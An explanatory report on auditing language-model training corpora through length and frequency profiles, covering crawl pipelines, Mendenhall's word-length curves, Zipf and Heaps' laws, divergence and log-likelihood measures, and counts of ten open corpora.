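# Word-length, document-length and token-frequency distributions as tools for auditing language-model training corpora

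## What a corpus profile is and what auditors use it for

A training corpus is a collection of documents, such as web pages, articles and code files, from which a language model learns. Modern corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a unit of text that the model processes, often a word or part of one). A person reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need about 114,000 years to finish it.

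People who want to know what such a corpus contains therefore rely on counts. They pick an attribute, which is any property that a program can compute for every document or token, such as mean word length or the number of lines. The distribution of that attribute over the corpus is a profile. For document length, the profile is a histogram showing how many documents have under 100 words, how many have between 100 and 200, and so on. The token-frequency profile gives each distinct token's share of all tokens in the corpus, and people usually plot it by rank, starting with the most common token. Profiles take little compute even at this scale, because a program can count letters without interpreting the text. Most of the difficulty is in working out what a given profile is evidence of.

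### From crawl to corpus

Most of the text comes from the web, and it passes through five steps on the way.

- **Crawl.** A program follows links and stores the pages it finds; many developers skip this labour and download the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation whose October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages.
- **Text extraction.** Software strips the HTML code, menus and advertisements from each page and keeps the main text.
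- **Language identification.** A small classifier guesses the language of each document and attaches a confidence score to the guess.
- **Heuristic filtering.** Simple rules remove every document whose attribute falls beyond a fixed value, the cut-off.
- **Removal of duplicates.** A program looks for identical or nearly identical documents and keeps one copy of each.

*FLUX* (2026), which presents its own pipeline, calls existing pipelines largely homogeneous in their core design. Their details still differ in ways that affect counts. FineWeb's developers accepted a page as English at a confidence of 0.65, while the developers of a newer corpus, documented in *CuraWeb* (2026), accepted anything above 0.5, so "English" covers slightly different material in each. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that the developers of a Hindi corpus tuned their cut-offs to the properties of Hindi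 text.

The order of the steps also varies, and a profile depends on when in the process it is taken. CuraWeb's 184.9 billion raw documents included only 41.4 billion distinct ones, an average of about four and a half copies of each. A page with a thousand copies contributes a thousand times to a word count of the raw documents, but only once after duplicates are removed.

### Words and tokens

A word is a unit of the language, while a token is a unit of one model's vocabulary and may be a word, part of a word or a phrase. The sentence "Cats dislike thunderstorms." has three words with an average length of eight letters. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might turn it into five: "Cats", "dislike", "thunder", "storms" and the full stop. The average length is now five characters, though the text hasn't changed. Another tokenizer might cut it differently.

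Chinese, unlike English, does not put spaces between words, so its mean word length depends on how a program splits the text. A program that splits 我喜欢北京大学 ("I like Peking University") at spaces will report a single word seven characters long. A program built to find Chinese words might return three (我, 喜欢, 北京大学), with a mean length of 2.3 characters. If it treats "Peking" and "University" as separate words, it returns four, and the mean falls to 1.75. A cut-off that suits one of these methods could throw out most of a corpus under another.

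Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, ran into this problem when they extended the FineWeb method to more than a thousand languages. They gathered word splitters from several software libraries, and where a language had none, they assigned it the splitter of its closest relative. This is a sensible compromise, but a word-length profile for such a language partly measures the borrowed splitter. They also compared tokenizers by their average number of tokens per word on Wikipedia text, since a tokenizer that splits one language more finely than another can put the first at a disadvantage. For the sentence about cats, that ratio is five to three.

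### What auditors want to know

In this report, an auditor is anyone who examines a corpus to learn what is in it, whether a developer about to train on it or an outsider with doubts about it. Auditors ask about contamination (does the corpus contain text that should not be there?), bias (how does it treat groups of people?) and composition (what share comes from each language, source, topic or period?).

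The word "contamination" needs care, because people use it for four different things and a method that finds one can miss the other three.

*Benchmark contamination* is the presence of questions or answers from a benchmark, a standard test for models, in the training corpus. A model that has seen the answers in training may score well from memory. Length profiles are nearly useless for detecting contamination, so an auditor has to search for the wording of the test items. If ten thousand test questions were in FineWeb2, a corpus of five billion documents, each as a separate document, they would make up 0.0002 percent of the documents, and no histogram of document lengths would show them.

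*Web spam*, which some papers call pollution, consists of pages made to attract clicks or search traffic, such as keyword lists and advertisements for gambling or pornography. It comes in much larger quantities. After removing duplicates, CuraWeb's developers used a blocklist of spam and adult sites to remove about 2.3 billion more documents.

*Machine-written text* is text that a language model wrote or revised. It counts as contamination only when it enters a corpus unintentionally. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists large-scale synthetic data as one of the four main sources of its corpus, alongside web pages, code and PDF documents. The concern is with unlabelled machine-written pages that are collected in the crawl.

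*Text in the wrong language* enters a corpus through errors in language identification. Penedo and colleagues point out that if a classifier has no label for a language, documents in that language are either lost or labelled as another language. Their remedy uses a simple profile, the distribution of the classifier's confidence scores for each language. They set the cut-off one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, documents scoring under 0.85 are removed. For Swahili, the models they trained did best with a cut-off of around 0.3, which still removed almost 65 percent of what the classifier had labelled Swahili. Some of the discarded text was presumably good Swahili, but an auditor can't determine how much from the removal rate.

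"Bias" can mean two things. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Data Measurements Tool* (2021) uses the word for stereotypes and prejudices about identity groups, in that case along the lines of gender and sexual orientation. It can also mean that a distribution leans to one side, which is properly called skew. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) lists skewness among the ordinary properties of a dataset, useful for deciding whether to rebalance or rescale it. A corpus with many short pages and a few enormous ones has a skewed length profile, which is not in itself unfair to anyone. Conversely, a corpus with a regular length profile might still pair "woman" with "smile" far more often than chance would, the kind of association *Measuring Data* gives as a sign of a stereotype. Skew in one attribute can be a clue to social bias, for instance if a filter on that attribute removes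 one group's writing more often than another's, but auditors have to show the connection.

The mix of languages in a corpus is relatively easy to measure. For example, about 40 percent of the documents in the Common Crawl archives that Penedo and colleagues used passed FineWeb's test for English. Topic, source and period are harder to measure because the text often carries no label, so auditors try to infer the mixture from the profile, assuming that different kinds of writing produce distributions with different shapes. That assumption is much older than language models, and it failed early on in an instructive way.

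### Mendenhall's curves

In 1851 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested in a letter that average word length might help settle who wrote the Epistles of St Paul. The American physicist Thomas Corwin Mendenhall built on the idea in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), which proposed counting how many words in each thousand had one letter, two letters, three letters and so on, and plotting the counts as a curve. He modelled the method on spectroscopy, in which hydrogen gives the same spectrum whether it comes from the ocean or the atmosphere. He hoped that every book by Dickens would likewise give the same curve.

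He had a good argument for preferring the curve to the average. Two consecutive samples from Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, a thousand words each, contained 4,507 and 4,508 letters. By mean word length they are the same text. The counts behind the means are another matter:

| Letters in word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
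| First sample | 25 | 169 | 232 | 187 | 109 | 78 | 79 | 48 | 28 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Second sample | 33 | 146 | 248 | 164 | 135 | 76 | 73 | 52 | 35 | 23 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The second sample has 26 more five-letter words and 23 fewer two-letter words. These differences almost exactly cancel in the average word length, which is a reason to prefer profiles to averages. But both samples are by Thackeray, so the differences also count slightly against Mendenhall's idea that each author has a characteristic curve. He attributed them to small samples and estimated that a hundred thousand words would be enough to establish an author's curve.

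A friend who counted *A Christmas Carol* for Mendenhall noticed that seven-letter words were more frequent wherever Scrooge appeared, because the name has seven letters. One frequent string can distort a profile, and in web data that string may be a cookie notice. Mendenhall also tested whether subject or audience could explain differences between curves. He compared two works by John Stuart Mill on different subjects, then two speeches that the businessman Edward Atkinson had given, one to workingmen and one to theology graduates. The curves in each pair looked alike, but all of these comparisons were between prose texts.

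In 1901 Mendenhall published a much larger study. American Scientist's *Belles lettres Meets Big Data* (2014) reports that he now admitted he had wanted all along to show that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. A philanthropist who favoured the theory paid two women in Worcester, Massachusetts, to count the letters in 400,000 words of Shakespeare and 200,000 of Bacon, calling out word lengths and pressing the buttons of a purpose-built machine. Bacon's curve peaked at three letters, as most English authors' curves do, but Shakespeare's peaked at four, which a computer survey of his complete works has since confirmed. The method seemed to have told the two authors apart.

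But Bacon's texts were prose and Shakespeare's were mostly blank verse. In the mid-1970s the statistician C. B. Williams tested whether this mattered by studying an author who wrote both, the Elizabethan poet Sir Philip Sidney. Grzybek (2007), in *Contributions to the Science of Text and Language*, quotes the result. Sidney's prose resembled Bacon's prose more than Sidney's own verse, and his verse resembled Shakespeare's plays more than his own prose. The gap between Sidney's prose and verse was almost exactly as large as the gap between Bacon and Shakespeare.

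In 1887, Mendenhall cautioned that matching curves would be weak proof of common authorship, since two writers' curves might happen to agree, but he thought strikingly different curves would be "quite conclusive" evidence against it. Sidney is a counterexample to the second claim. Grzybek notes that Williams ran no significance test, and Sidney is only one poet, but one clear case is enough to refute a claim that strong. Word lengths may still carry information about authors, but this comparison could not separate authorship from form.

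An auditor who compares two web corpora faces Mendenhall's problem with more variables. If one corpus has shorter words, it may contain more conversation, more spam or more pages by young writers, or its developers may have used a different text extractor. Grzybek would distrust the comparison altogether, because he holds that word lengths follow regularities within a single text, and that these no longer hold in a corpus, which is a mixture and so only a "quasi text". This is a fair objection to using corpora to discover laws of language, but it has less force against an audit, because the auditor wants to know what the mixture is.

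### From books to datasets

Early builders of text collections routinely measured them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the habit weakened as datasets grew and developers began to value quantity and efficiency over other qualities. Two proposals to revive it came in the early 2020s, both largely from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models.

The Data Measurements Tool, released in November 2021, is an open-source library with a no-code interface. Hugging Face built it because developers were scraping data with little attention to what the sources represented, and because people from other disciplines who might have helped couldn't access the raw data without writing code. For each dataset, the tool reports missing values, duplicates, vocabulary size and the distribution of text lengths. It also measures how closely word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's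 frequency in natural language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. A poor fit can point to unwanted text such as HTML markup, though Hugging Face advises caution about its own rule of thumb for what counts as unnatural. To check for social bias, the tool starts with a short list of identity terms and scores how much more often pairs of words occur together than chance would predict. The first version covered a few popular English datasets.

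*Measuring Data*, by Mitchell and colleagues, supplied the theory a year later. It defines a data measurement as something that quantifies a property of the data, can be calculated from the data's composition, and can be built up or derived from units such as characters, words or sentences. It sorts existing measurements into five families: distance (how far apart two items or distributions are), density (how tightly items cluster), diversity, tendency (averages, spread, fit to Zipf's law) and association (which items go together). Word-length and document-length profiles belong to tendency, and comparisons between whole corpora use distance. A developer can track average sentence length across batches of collected text to decide which source to keep using, and can publish such figures so that others can compare finished datasets. Developers can also apply the same measurements to a model's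 output to reveal patterns the model has learned.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that numbers without context can lend "an undeserved veneer of objectivity" to a partial view of the data. Many measurements also depend on an outside model. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a particular language model predicts a text, so perplexity figures are comparable only if they come from the same model. Word length in English largely avoids this problem. In Chinese or Thai, however, measuring it requires a program to find the words, and two auditors who choose different programs will publish different profiles of the same corpus.

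## How length and frequency profiles are computed and compared

Three tiny documents are enough to show how the profiles work. One is an advertisement, one is an error page and one is an ordinary sentence:

1. Cheap flights! Cheap hotels!
2. Page not found.
3. The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat by the door.

Before a program can count anything, it has to cut the text into units, a step called segmentation. Even in English, this requires choices. If the program splits at spaces, drops punctuation and treats "The" and "the" as one word, it finds 20 words.

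| Document | Words | Letters | Mean word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (advertisement) | 4 | 23 | 5.75 |
| 2 (error page) | 3 | 12 | 4.00 |
| 3 (sentence) | 13 | 38 | 2.92 |
| All | 20 | 73 | 3.65 |

Pooling the words of all three documents gives the word-length histogram:

| Letters in word | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 2 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a heuristic filter removes every document with a mean word length below three. It keeps the advertisement and the error page but removes the sentence, whose mean is 2.92. If the program had left punctuation attached to the words, "door." would have five characters, the mean would be exactly 3.00, and the filter would keep the sentence. Few real documents are this close to a cut-off, but a corpus of several hundred million will always contain some.

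Auditors can use existing word-boundary rules instead of inventing their own. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a toolkit for counting in large corpora and applied it to ten of them. They used the Unicode standard's word-boundary rules throughout, so their figures for different corpora are at least comparable with one another.

### Weighting by document and weighting by word

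Dividing the total letters in the toy corpus by the total words gives a mean word length of 3.65, while averaging the three document means gives 4.22. Both are valid, but the pooled figure describes the typical word and the other describes the typical document. They differ because the third document holds 65 percent of the words but is only a third of the documents.

The choice affects word frequencies even more:

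| Word | Count | Share of all words | Average share per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 20% | 10.3% |
| cheap | 2 | 10% | 16.7% |
| sat | 2 | 10% | 5.1% |
| page, not, found (each) | 1 | 5% | 11.1% |
| flights, hotels (each) | 1 | 5% | 8.3% |
| cat, on, mat, and, dog, by, door (each) | 1 | 5% | 2.6% |

"The" ranks first by share of all words, as it does in nearly any English text. When every document has equal weight, "cheap" ranks first and "the" drops to fifth, behind every word on the error page.

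Counting by document and counting by token can also give different results in real corpora. In C4, an English web corpus of 365 million documents, Elazar and colleagues found that the New York Times website has the most documents, while Google Patents has the most tokens, presumably because patents are long. Each makes up less than 0.05 percent of the corpus. A model trains on tokens, so figures pooled over all tokens are usually closer to what it learns from. But filters remove whole documents, so anyone choosing a cut-off needs the distribution over documents.

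A summary of document length depends on whether it gives equal weight to each document or to each word. In a corpus of three documents with 3, 4 and 13 words, the median length is 4 words. But a word picked at random comes from a document with 9.7 words on average, because most of the words are in the longest document.

### Counting at scale

A real corpus needs many processors, and programs usually divide the work using map-reduce. Each processor builds a table of counts for its share of the documents (the map step), and the program then adds the tables together (the reduce step). The combined counts are exact however the documents are divided. To compute an average, the program has to combine the totals and divide only at the end, because averaging the processors' averages can give the wrong answer, as the toy corpus shows. It also can't compute the overall median from the processors' medians,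 but it can read the median off a merged histogram.

This works as long as the table fits in memory, which a table of document lengths easily does. Elazar and colleagues computed the length distribution of C4 in about nine minutes on a machine with 224 processors, for an estimated $1.40.

Sequences of tokens are much harder to count. C4 has about 154 billion tokens, and nearly every one of them begins a sequence of ten. Many of those sequences occur only once, and a table with a row for each would be too large to fit in memory. The program instead counts approximately, using a hash function, which turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. It sets up a table with a fixed number of slots, all starting at zero. For each sequence in the corpus, it computes the hash and adds one to the matching slot, without storing the sequence. It also keeps a short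 list of the sequences with the highest counts so far. Finding the most common ten-token sequences in C4 this way still took almost nine hours and cost about $83.

The drawback of this method is collisions, in which two different sequences share a slot and the slot holds the sum of their counts. Collisions can only raise a count, so the figures for the most common sequences are upper limits. A rare sequence that shares a slot with a common one will look common and be missing from a list of the rarest. The number of occupied slots also underestimates the number of distinct sequences. With m distinct sequences and B slots, about B(1 − e^(−m/B)) slots are occupied. A billion sequences in a billion slots occupy only 632 million of them, so the estimate is 37 percent too low. With ten billion slots, the error falls to about 5 percent.

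A published hashed count is therefore hard to interpret without the table's size. An auditor can also check for collisions by repeating the count with a different hash function, which is unlikely to produce the same ones. Elazar and colleagues did this when they hashed whole texts to find duplicate documents, and none of the counts for more than seven billion hashes changed.

Document lengths are hard to display in a histogram with equal bins because they vary so widely. The longest document in The Pile, an open corpus of web pages, books, code and other sources, is an encyclopedia of 28,121,329 tokens. Bins of 100 tokens would require more than 281,000 bins to reach it, and nearly all of those towards the end would be empty. Logarithmic bins, each twice as wide as the one before (1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), cover the same range with only 25 bins.

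When bins get wider as length increases, a bar further to the right can be tall just because it covers more lengths. Dividing each count by the width of its bin corrects for this. Wide bins can also hide spikes. If a developer has cut off a batch of documents at exactly 10,000 characters, the spike won't be visible in a bin running from 8,192 to 16,383. It therefore helps to look at exact lengths too, and Elazar and colleagues searched for single lengths that were much more common than their neighbours.

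### Fitting Zipf's law

In any language a few words do most of the work. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* (the study of that name) gives the figure for English: 0.3 percent of distinct words account for half of all words used. Zipf's law describes this unevenness with a formula:

f(r) = C / r^a

Here f(r) is the frequency of the word at rank r, C is a constant that depends on the size of the corpus, and the exponent a is close to 1 for most natural language. If a is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first. In the example collection in *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of" just over 36,000, which is close to half.

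Taking logarithms of both sides gives log f(r) = log C − a log r, which is a straight line with a slope of −a on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The traditional way to find a is to fit a line to the points by least squares. For the thousand most common words in the same collection, the slope is −0.98.

A straight line on log-log axes is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested fitting methods by generating 10,000 whole numbers from a power law (the family that includes Zipf's formula) with an exponent of 2.5, then trying to recover the exponent. A least-squares line through the histogram gave 1.5. A line through a plot of values by rank, the version people use for words, gave a closer estimate of 2.57. But its stated margin of error was 0.006, less than a tenth of the actual error of 0.07, so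 a researcher who didn't already know the exponent would have had no warning that the estimate was off.

Their own recommendation is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For whole numbers a good approximation is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / (x_min − ½))

where the x_i are the n values that are at least x_min, the point from which the power law is supposed to hold. On the artificial data, the exact version of this method gave 2.49. Clauset and colleagues choose x_min by trying different values and keeping the one for which the data above it lie closest to the fitted curve.

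The exponent α in this formula describes how many words have a given frequency. It differs from the a in Zipf's law, which matters when comparing published figures. If f(r) = C / r^a, then (C/x)^(1/a) words occur at least x times, and the number that occur exactly x times falls off as x^(−(1 + 1/a)). A Zipf exponent of 1 therefore corresponds to an α of 2.

Even a better fitting method can't show whether data follow a power law, because it returns an exponent for any data. Visual inspection is also unreliable. When Clauset and colleagues drew a hundred values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. To test a fit, they generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measure how far each one deviates from it by chance. They reject the power law if fewer than one in ten deviates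 as far as the real data does. They then check whether another distribution fits better.

Word frequencies fit Zipf's law in some texts but not in others. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg. The best version was compatible with a little over 40 percent of the books across the whole range of frequencies. That is a good result for such a simple formula, but more than half of ordinary English books may still fail the test. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, found that in larger collections the law holds for words over at most three to four orders of magnitude before a clear break.

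*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) also describes a flaw in the rank-frequency plot itself. People normally take a word's rank and its frequency from the same counts. A word that is overrepresented in the sample by chance then gets both a higher frequency and a higher rank, and these correlated errors make the curve look neater than it is. In a 10,000-word text from a language of 1,000 equally common words, each word should occur ten times, but by chance the most frequent will occur about 21 times and the least frequent once or twice. Sorted by rank, these counts form a smooth falling curve even though all the words are equally common in the language.

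Piantadosi splits the corpus at random, as if tossing a coin for every occurrence of every word, and takes ranks from one half and frequencies from the other. For the imaginary language, the curve is then flat. For the American National Corpus, a collection of written American English, it still falls almost as Zipf's law predicts (he used a variant that adds a constant to the rank). But the frequencies deviate above and below the fitted line in a regular pattern, even among the 25 most common words, and Piantadosi concludes that language is only "near-Zipfian". In a corpus of trillions of tokens, his correction matters mainly for the rarest words, since some always occur only once or twice. It will hardly change the results for common words, whose counts are too large for chance to matter.

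An auditor shouldn't read much into a good fit to Zipf's law, because randomly typed text can fit it too. A small departure from the law doesn't prove that something is wrong with a corpus, since ordinary books also depart from it. Finding where the departure occurs and looking up the words there is more useful. Training experiments are needed to test whether a closer fit also predicts a better model.

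The exponent also depends on the unit counted. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, compared word forms with lemmas (dictionary forms, so that "sat" counts as "sit") in long literary texts in four languages. Both followed Zipf's law over several orders of magnitude, but their exponents were not exactly the same in every text.

The effect is much larger with the tokens of a language model. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. In the toy corpus, the first merge would be "h" with "e", which occur together four times in "the" and twice in "cheap". Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, fitted the exponent after different numbers of merges and found that it moved towards Zipf's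 value as merges increased. Two auditors with different tokenizers can therefore report different exponents for the same text. Berman and Stapleton also found the ends of the curve unreliable. When they estimated the whole distribution from the frequency of one token, the estimate was steadiest when that token ranked between about 100 and 2,000.

### Vocabulary size and Heaps' law

A longer text contains more distinct words, but the growth slows as more of the words repeat earlier ones. Heaps' law expresses this as V = K n^b, where V is the number of distinct words, n is the total number of words, and K and b are constants for a given kind of text, with b below 1.

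The law follows roughly from Zipf's. A word with share p of the language occurs about np times in a sample of n words, so the sample will mostly contain the words for which np is at least 1. If shares fall with rank as 1/r^a, those are the words down to a rank proportional to n^(1/a), so b equals 1/a when a is above 1. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) uses an exponent of 1.77 for its English data, which gives a b of about 0.56.

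Vocabulary sizes are therefore not comparable between corpora of different sizes. If text follows Heaps' law, V = Kn^b, with K = 50 and b = 0.5, a million words of it contain 50,000 distinct words and a hundred million contain 500,000. The larger corpus has ten times the vocabulary only because it contains more of the same text.

The type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total, also depends on corpus size. It is 5 percent for the smaller corpus and 0.5 percent for the larger. Under Heaps' law the ratio equals K n^(b − 1), so it falls as the corpus grows. In the toy corpus, "Page not found" has the highest ratio because its three words are all distinct.

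The ratio of distinct words to total words can rank two corpora of different sizes in the wrong order. Suppose corpus A has 50,000 distinct words in a million, and corpus B has 800,000 in a hundred million. The ratios are 5 and 0.8 percent, so A looks far more varied. But if the number of distinct words grows with the square root of corpus size in both (b = 0.5), a million words of B would contain 80,000 distinct words, compared with A's 50,000.

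To compare vocabulary sizes fairly, an auditor can draw samples with the same number of words from each corpus and count the distinct words in each sample. The samples must also be drawn the same way, because a thousand consecutive words from one article repeat the terms of its subject more than a thousand words from a thousand pages do. Heaps' law applies only to open vocabularies. A finished tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, so V stops growing once a corpus has used them all.

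### Measuring the distance between two profiles

Lengths have a natural order from short to long, so length profiles are usually compared using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For every length, the program calculates the share of each corpus at or below that length. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any length.

In Mendenhall's first thousand-word sample from *Vanity Fair*, 613 words have four letters or fewer, compared with 591 in his second. No other length cutoff gives a larger gap, so the distance between the samples is 0.022. For two random samples of this size, the distance would have to exceed roughly 0.06 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so Mendenhall seems to have been right to attribute the difference to his small samples.

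This distance is insensitive to the extremes, as Clauset and colleagues note, because both cumulative shares must start at zero and end at one. If the longest 1 percent of documents in a corpus became a thousand times longer, the distance from the original could not exceed 0.01, though the token count might grow many times over.

Tokens have no natural order, so they need a different measure, and the common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, which measures how unpredictable the next token is when each token i has a share p_i. For two corpora with token shares p and q, the divergence is

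D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two corpora is the entropy of an equal mixture of the two minus their average entropy. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no token in common. Gerlach and colleagues interpret it as the average amount of information that one randomly chosen token carries about which corpus it came from. In their example, two corpora are identical except that one always has "lorry" where the other has "truck". If the word makes up 0.01 percent of each corpus, the divergence is 0.0001.

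Any two documents in the toy corpus have the maximum divergence of 1 because they share no words. They are all plain English, but they are too short for their vocabularies to overlap. Much larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. Gerlach and colleagues drew pairs of samples from a single distribution based on English word frequencies, so the true divergence was zero. With 100,000 words in each sample, the measured value was still about 0.1. For a distribution without a long tail of rare words, it was about 0.001. When they compared English books from different years, with around a billion words per year, chance still accounted for about 10 percent of the measured divergence.

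A raw divergence is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. An auditor can get one by pooling the two corpora, drawing two random samples of the original sizes from the pool, and computing the divergence between them. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of a real difference.

Gerlach and colleagues also offer a version of the measure with an adjustable setting. If a word with share p in one corpus is replaced by a different word in the other, it adds an amount proportional to p in the ordinary version and to p² in the version they recommend for practical use. Squaring makes rare words almost irrelevant, so the sampling error shrinks much faster as the sample grows. It also makes the measure nearly insensitive to specialist vocabulary, which may be what an auditor wants to find. The choice of version can reverse a conclusion, as it does for English, which changed less between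 1850 and 1900 than between 1900 and 1950 by the ordinary measure but more by the squared one.

Elazar and colleagues compared corpora only on their most common words. This is reasonable for a first look at which corpora resemble each other, though two corpora could match closely on common words and still cover different subjects.

### Testing a single word

A divergence gives one number for a whole vocabulary. To find which words account for it, auditors test each word separately, most often with the log-likelihood statistic that Dunning (1993) proposed in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*.

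Suppose that a word occurs 400 times in one corpus and 100 times in another, and that each corpus has a million words. If the word were equally common in both, the best guess would be 250 occurrences in each. The statistic compares the observed counts (O) with these expected counts (E):

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E) = 2 × (400 ln(400/250) + 100 ln(100/250)) ≈ 193

The full version adds two terms for all the other words in each corpus, which here changes the result by less than 0.1. If there were no real difference, G² would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and 10.83 only 0.1 percent of the time. A value of 193 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance if the occurrences are independent.

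Before Dunning, researchers mostly used Pearson's chi-squared test, which gives a similar value for this word, about 180. Pearson's test is unreliable for rare words because it relies on the normal distribution, which fits small counts poorly. Dunning's example is a word with an expected count of 0.01 in a text of a hundred words. The chance that it occurs at least once is about 1 percent, but the normal distribution gives about 3 in 10^23.

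Pearson's test can overstate differences in the frequency of rare words, which make up much of ordinary text. Words with a frequency below one in 50,000 accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the newswire text that Dunning examined. For a word that occurs three times in a sample of 10,000 words and three times in a corpus of a million, Pearson's test gives about 147, nearly as much as for the word with 400 occurrences against 100. The log-likelihood statistic gives about 19, which is still significant but far more sensible for three occurrences that may all come from one page.

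### When every difference is significant

Dunning was worried about small counts. Kilgarriff (2005) describes the opposite problem, with large ones, in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*. The null hypothesis of a significance test here is that both corpora are random draws from the same pool of words. People don't choose words at random, so this hypothesis is always false, and with enough data the test will always reject it.

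Suppose a word occurs 1,010,000 times in one corpus and 1,000,000 times in another of the same size. Few auditors would care about a 1 percent difference, but G² is about 50, far above the usual significance thresholds. With a hundredth of the data and the same 1 percent difference, G² would be 0.5, and the word would not be flagged. G² grows in proportion to corpus size, so in a corpus of trillions of tokens almost every common word will exceed those thresholds. Length profiles have the same problem. With a billion documents on each side, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.0001 is significant.

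Kilgarriff backed this up with an experiment on the 820 texts in the written part of the British National Corpus that had at least 20,000 words. He randomly assigned half of the texts to each of two corpora, so the two differed only by chance. He then computed each word's contribution to a chi-squared test. If he had shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, the average contribution would have been 0.5. It was 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group.

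Size only partly explains this result. Words also cluster within texts, because a text about chandeliers mentions chandeliers many times and each author has habits with small words like "the" and "not". The test treats every occurrence as a separate piece of evidence, but the number of independent pieces is closer to the number of texts. An auditor can address this with Kilgarriff's design, shuffling whole documents between the two corpora many times and counting how often the shuffled corpora differ as much as the real ones.

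Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should give up significance tests altogether, because a collection of texts is not a random sample of a language. This is a serious objection for linguists, who want to draw conclusions about English. Auditors often have a simpler task. If they have counted every token in two corpora, a 1 percent difference between them is a fact about those corpora and needs no significance test. A test makes sense when they have counted only a random sample of the documents.

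The common reply to Kilgarriff is to report the size of the difference directly, as an effect size. CASS's *Log Ratio*, from a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, explains one such measure. The measure divides a word's relative frequency in one corpus by its relative frequency in the other and takes the base-2 logarithm, so each additional point represents a doubling of the ratio. The word with 400 occurrences against 100 scores 2, and the word with 1,010,000 against 1,000,000 scores 0.014. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics* lists an alternative, %DIFF, which expresses the same comparison as a percentage, giving 300 percent for the first word and 1 percent for the second.

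Effect sizes can also mislead when words are rare. If a word never occurs in one of the corpora, the ratio involves dividing by zero, which some researchers avoid by replacing the zero with a tiny constant. Anthony (2022), who developed the corpus program AntConc, objects in the post *Effect size measures for Keyword analysis* that this pushes extreme outliers to the top of the list. A misspelling that occurs once in one corpus and never in the other would outrank the word that occurs 400 times in one and 100 times in the other. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to use both kinds of measure, discarding words for which G² or the raw count is too low to trust and ranking the rest by effect size.

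Neither measure accounts for how a word's occurrences are spread across documents. A word can have a Log Ratio of 2 because it is four times as common across thousands of pages, or because one page repeats it 300 times. AntConc includes a statistic that addresses this by applying the log-likelihood formula to the number of documents that contain the word instead of the number of occurrences. In the toy corpus, "the" and "cheap" would then each have a count of one document.

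## What full counts of open corpora have found

Outsiders can count everything in a corpus only if its developers have released it. For released corpora, the main reference is still the work of Elazar and colleagues, who used the same tools to measure ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They ran sixteen analyses. Seven describe general make-up, such as size, websites, languages and dates, and three assess quality through repeated sequences, duplicates and document lengths. Four cover the presence of test questions, personal information and toxic language, and the sentiment of text about demographic groups. The last two compare the corpora with one another. The researchers did the counting on a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, and used a search engine on a separate cluster to find documents containing a given string.

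| Corpus | Contents | Documents | Tokens | Median tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 8 million | 7.8 billion | 634 |
| C4 | Web pages | 365 million | 154 billion | 227 |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 3.9 billion | 2.7 trillion | 397 |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 432 million | 476 billion | 423 |
| The Pile | 22 mixed sources | 211 million | 286 billion | 361 |
| RedPajama | Copy of the recipe for Meta's LLaMA models | 930 million | 1.0 trillion | 514 |
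| S2ORC | Academic papers | 11 million | 60 billion | 4,538 |
| peS2o | Cleaned version of S2ORC | 8 million | 44 billion | 4,582 |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 2.3 billion | 30 billion | 10 |
| The Stack | Computer code | 545 million | 1.5 trillion | 430 |

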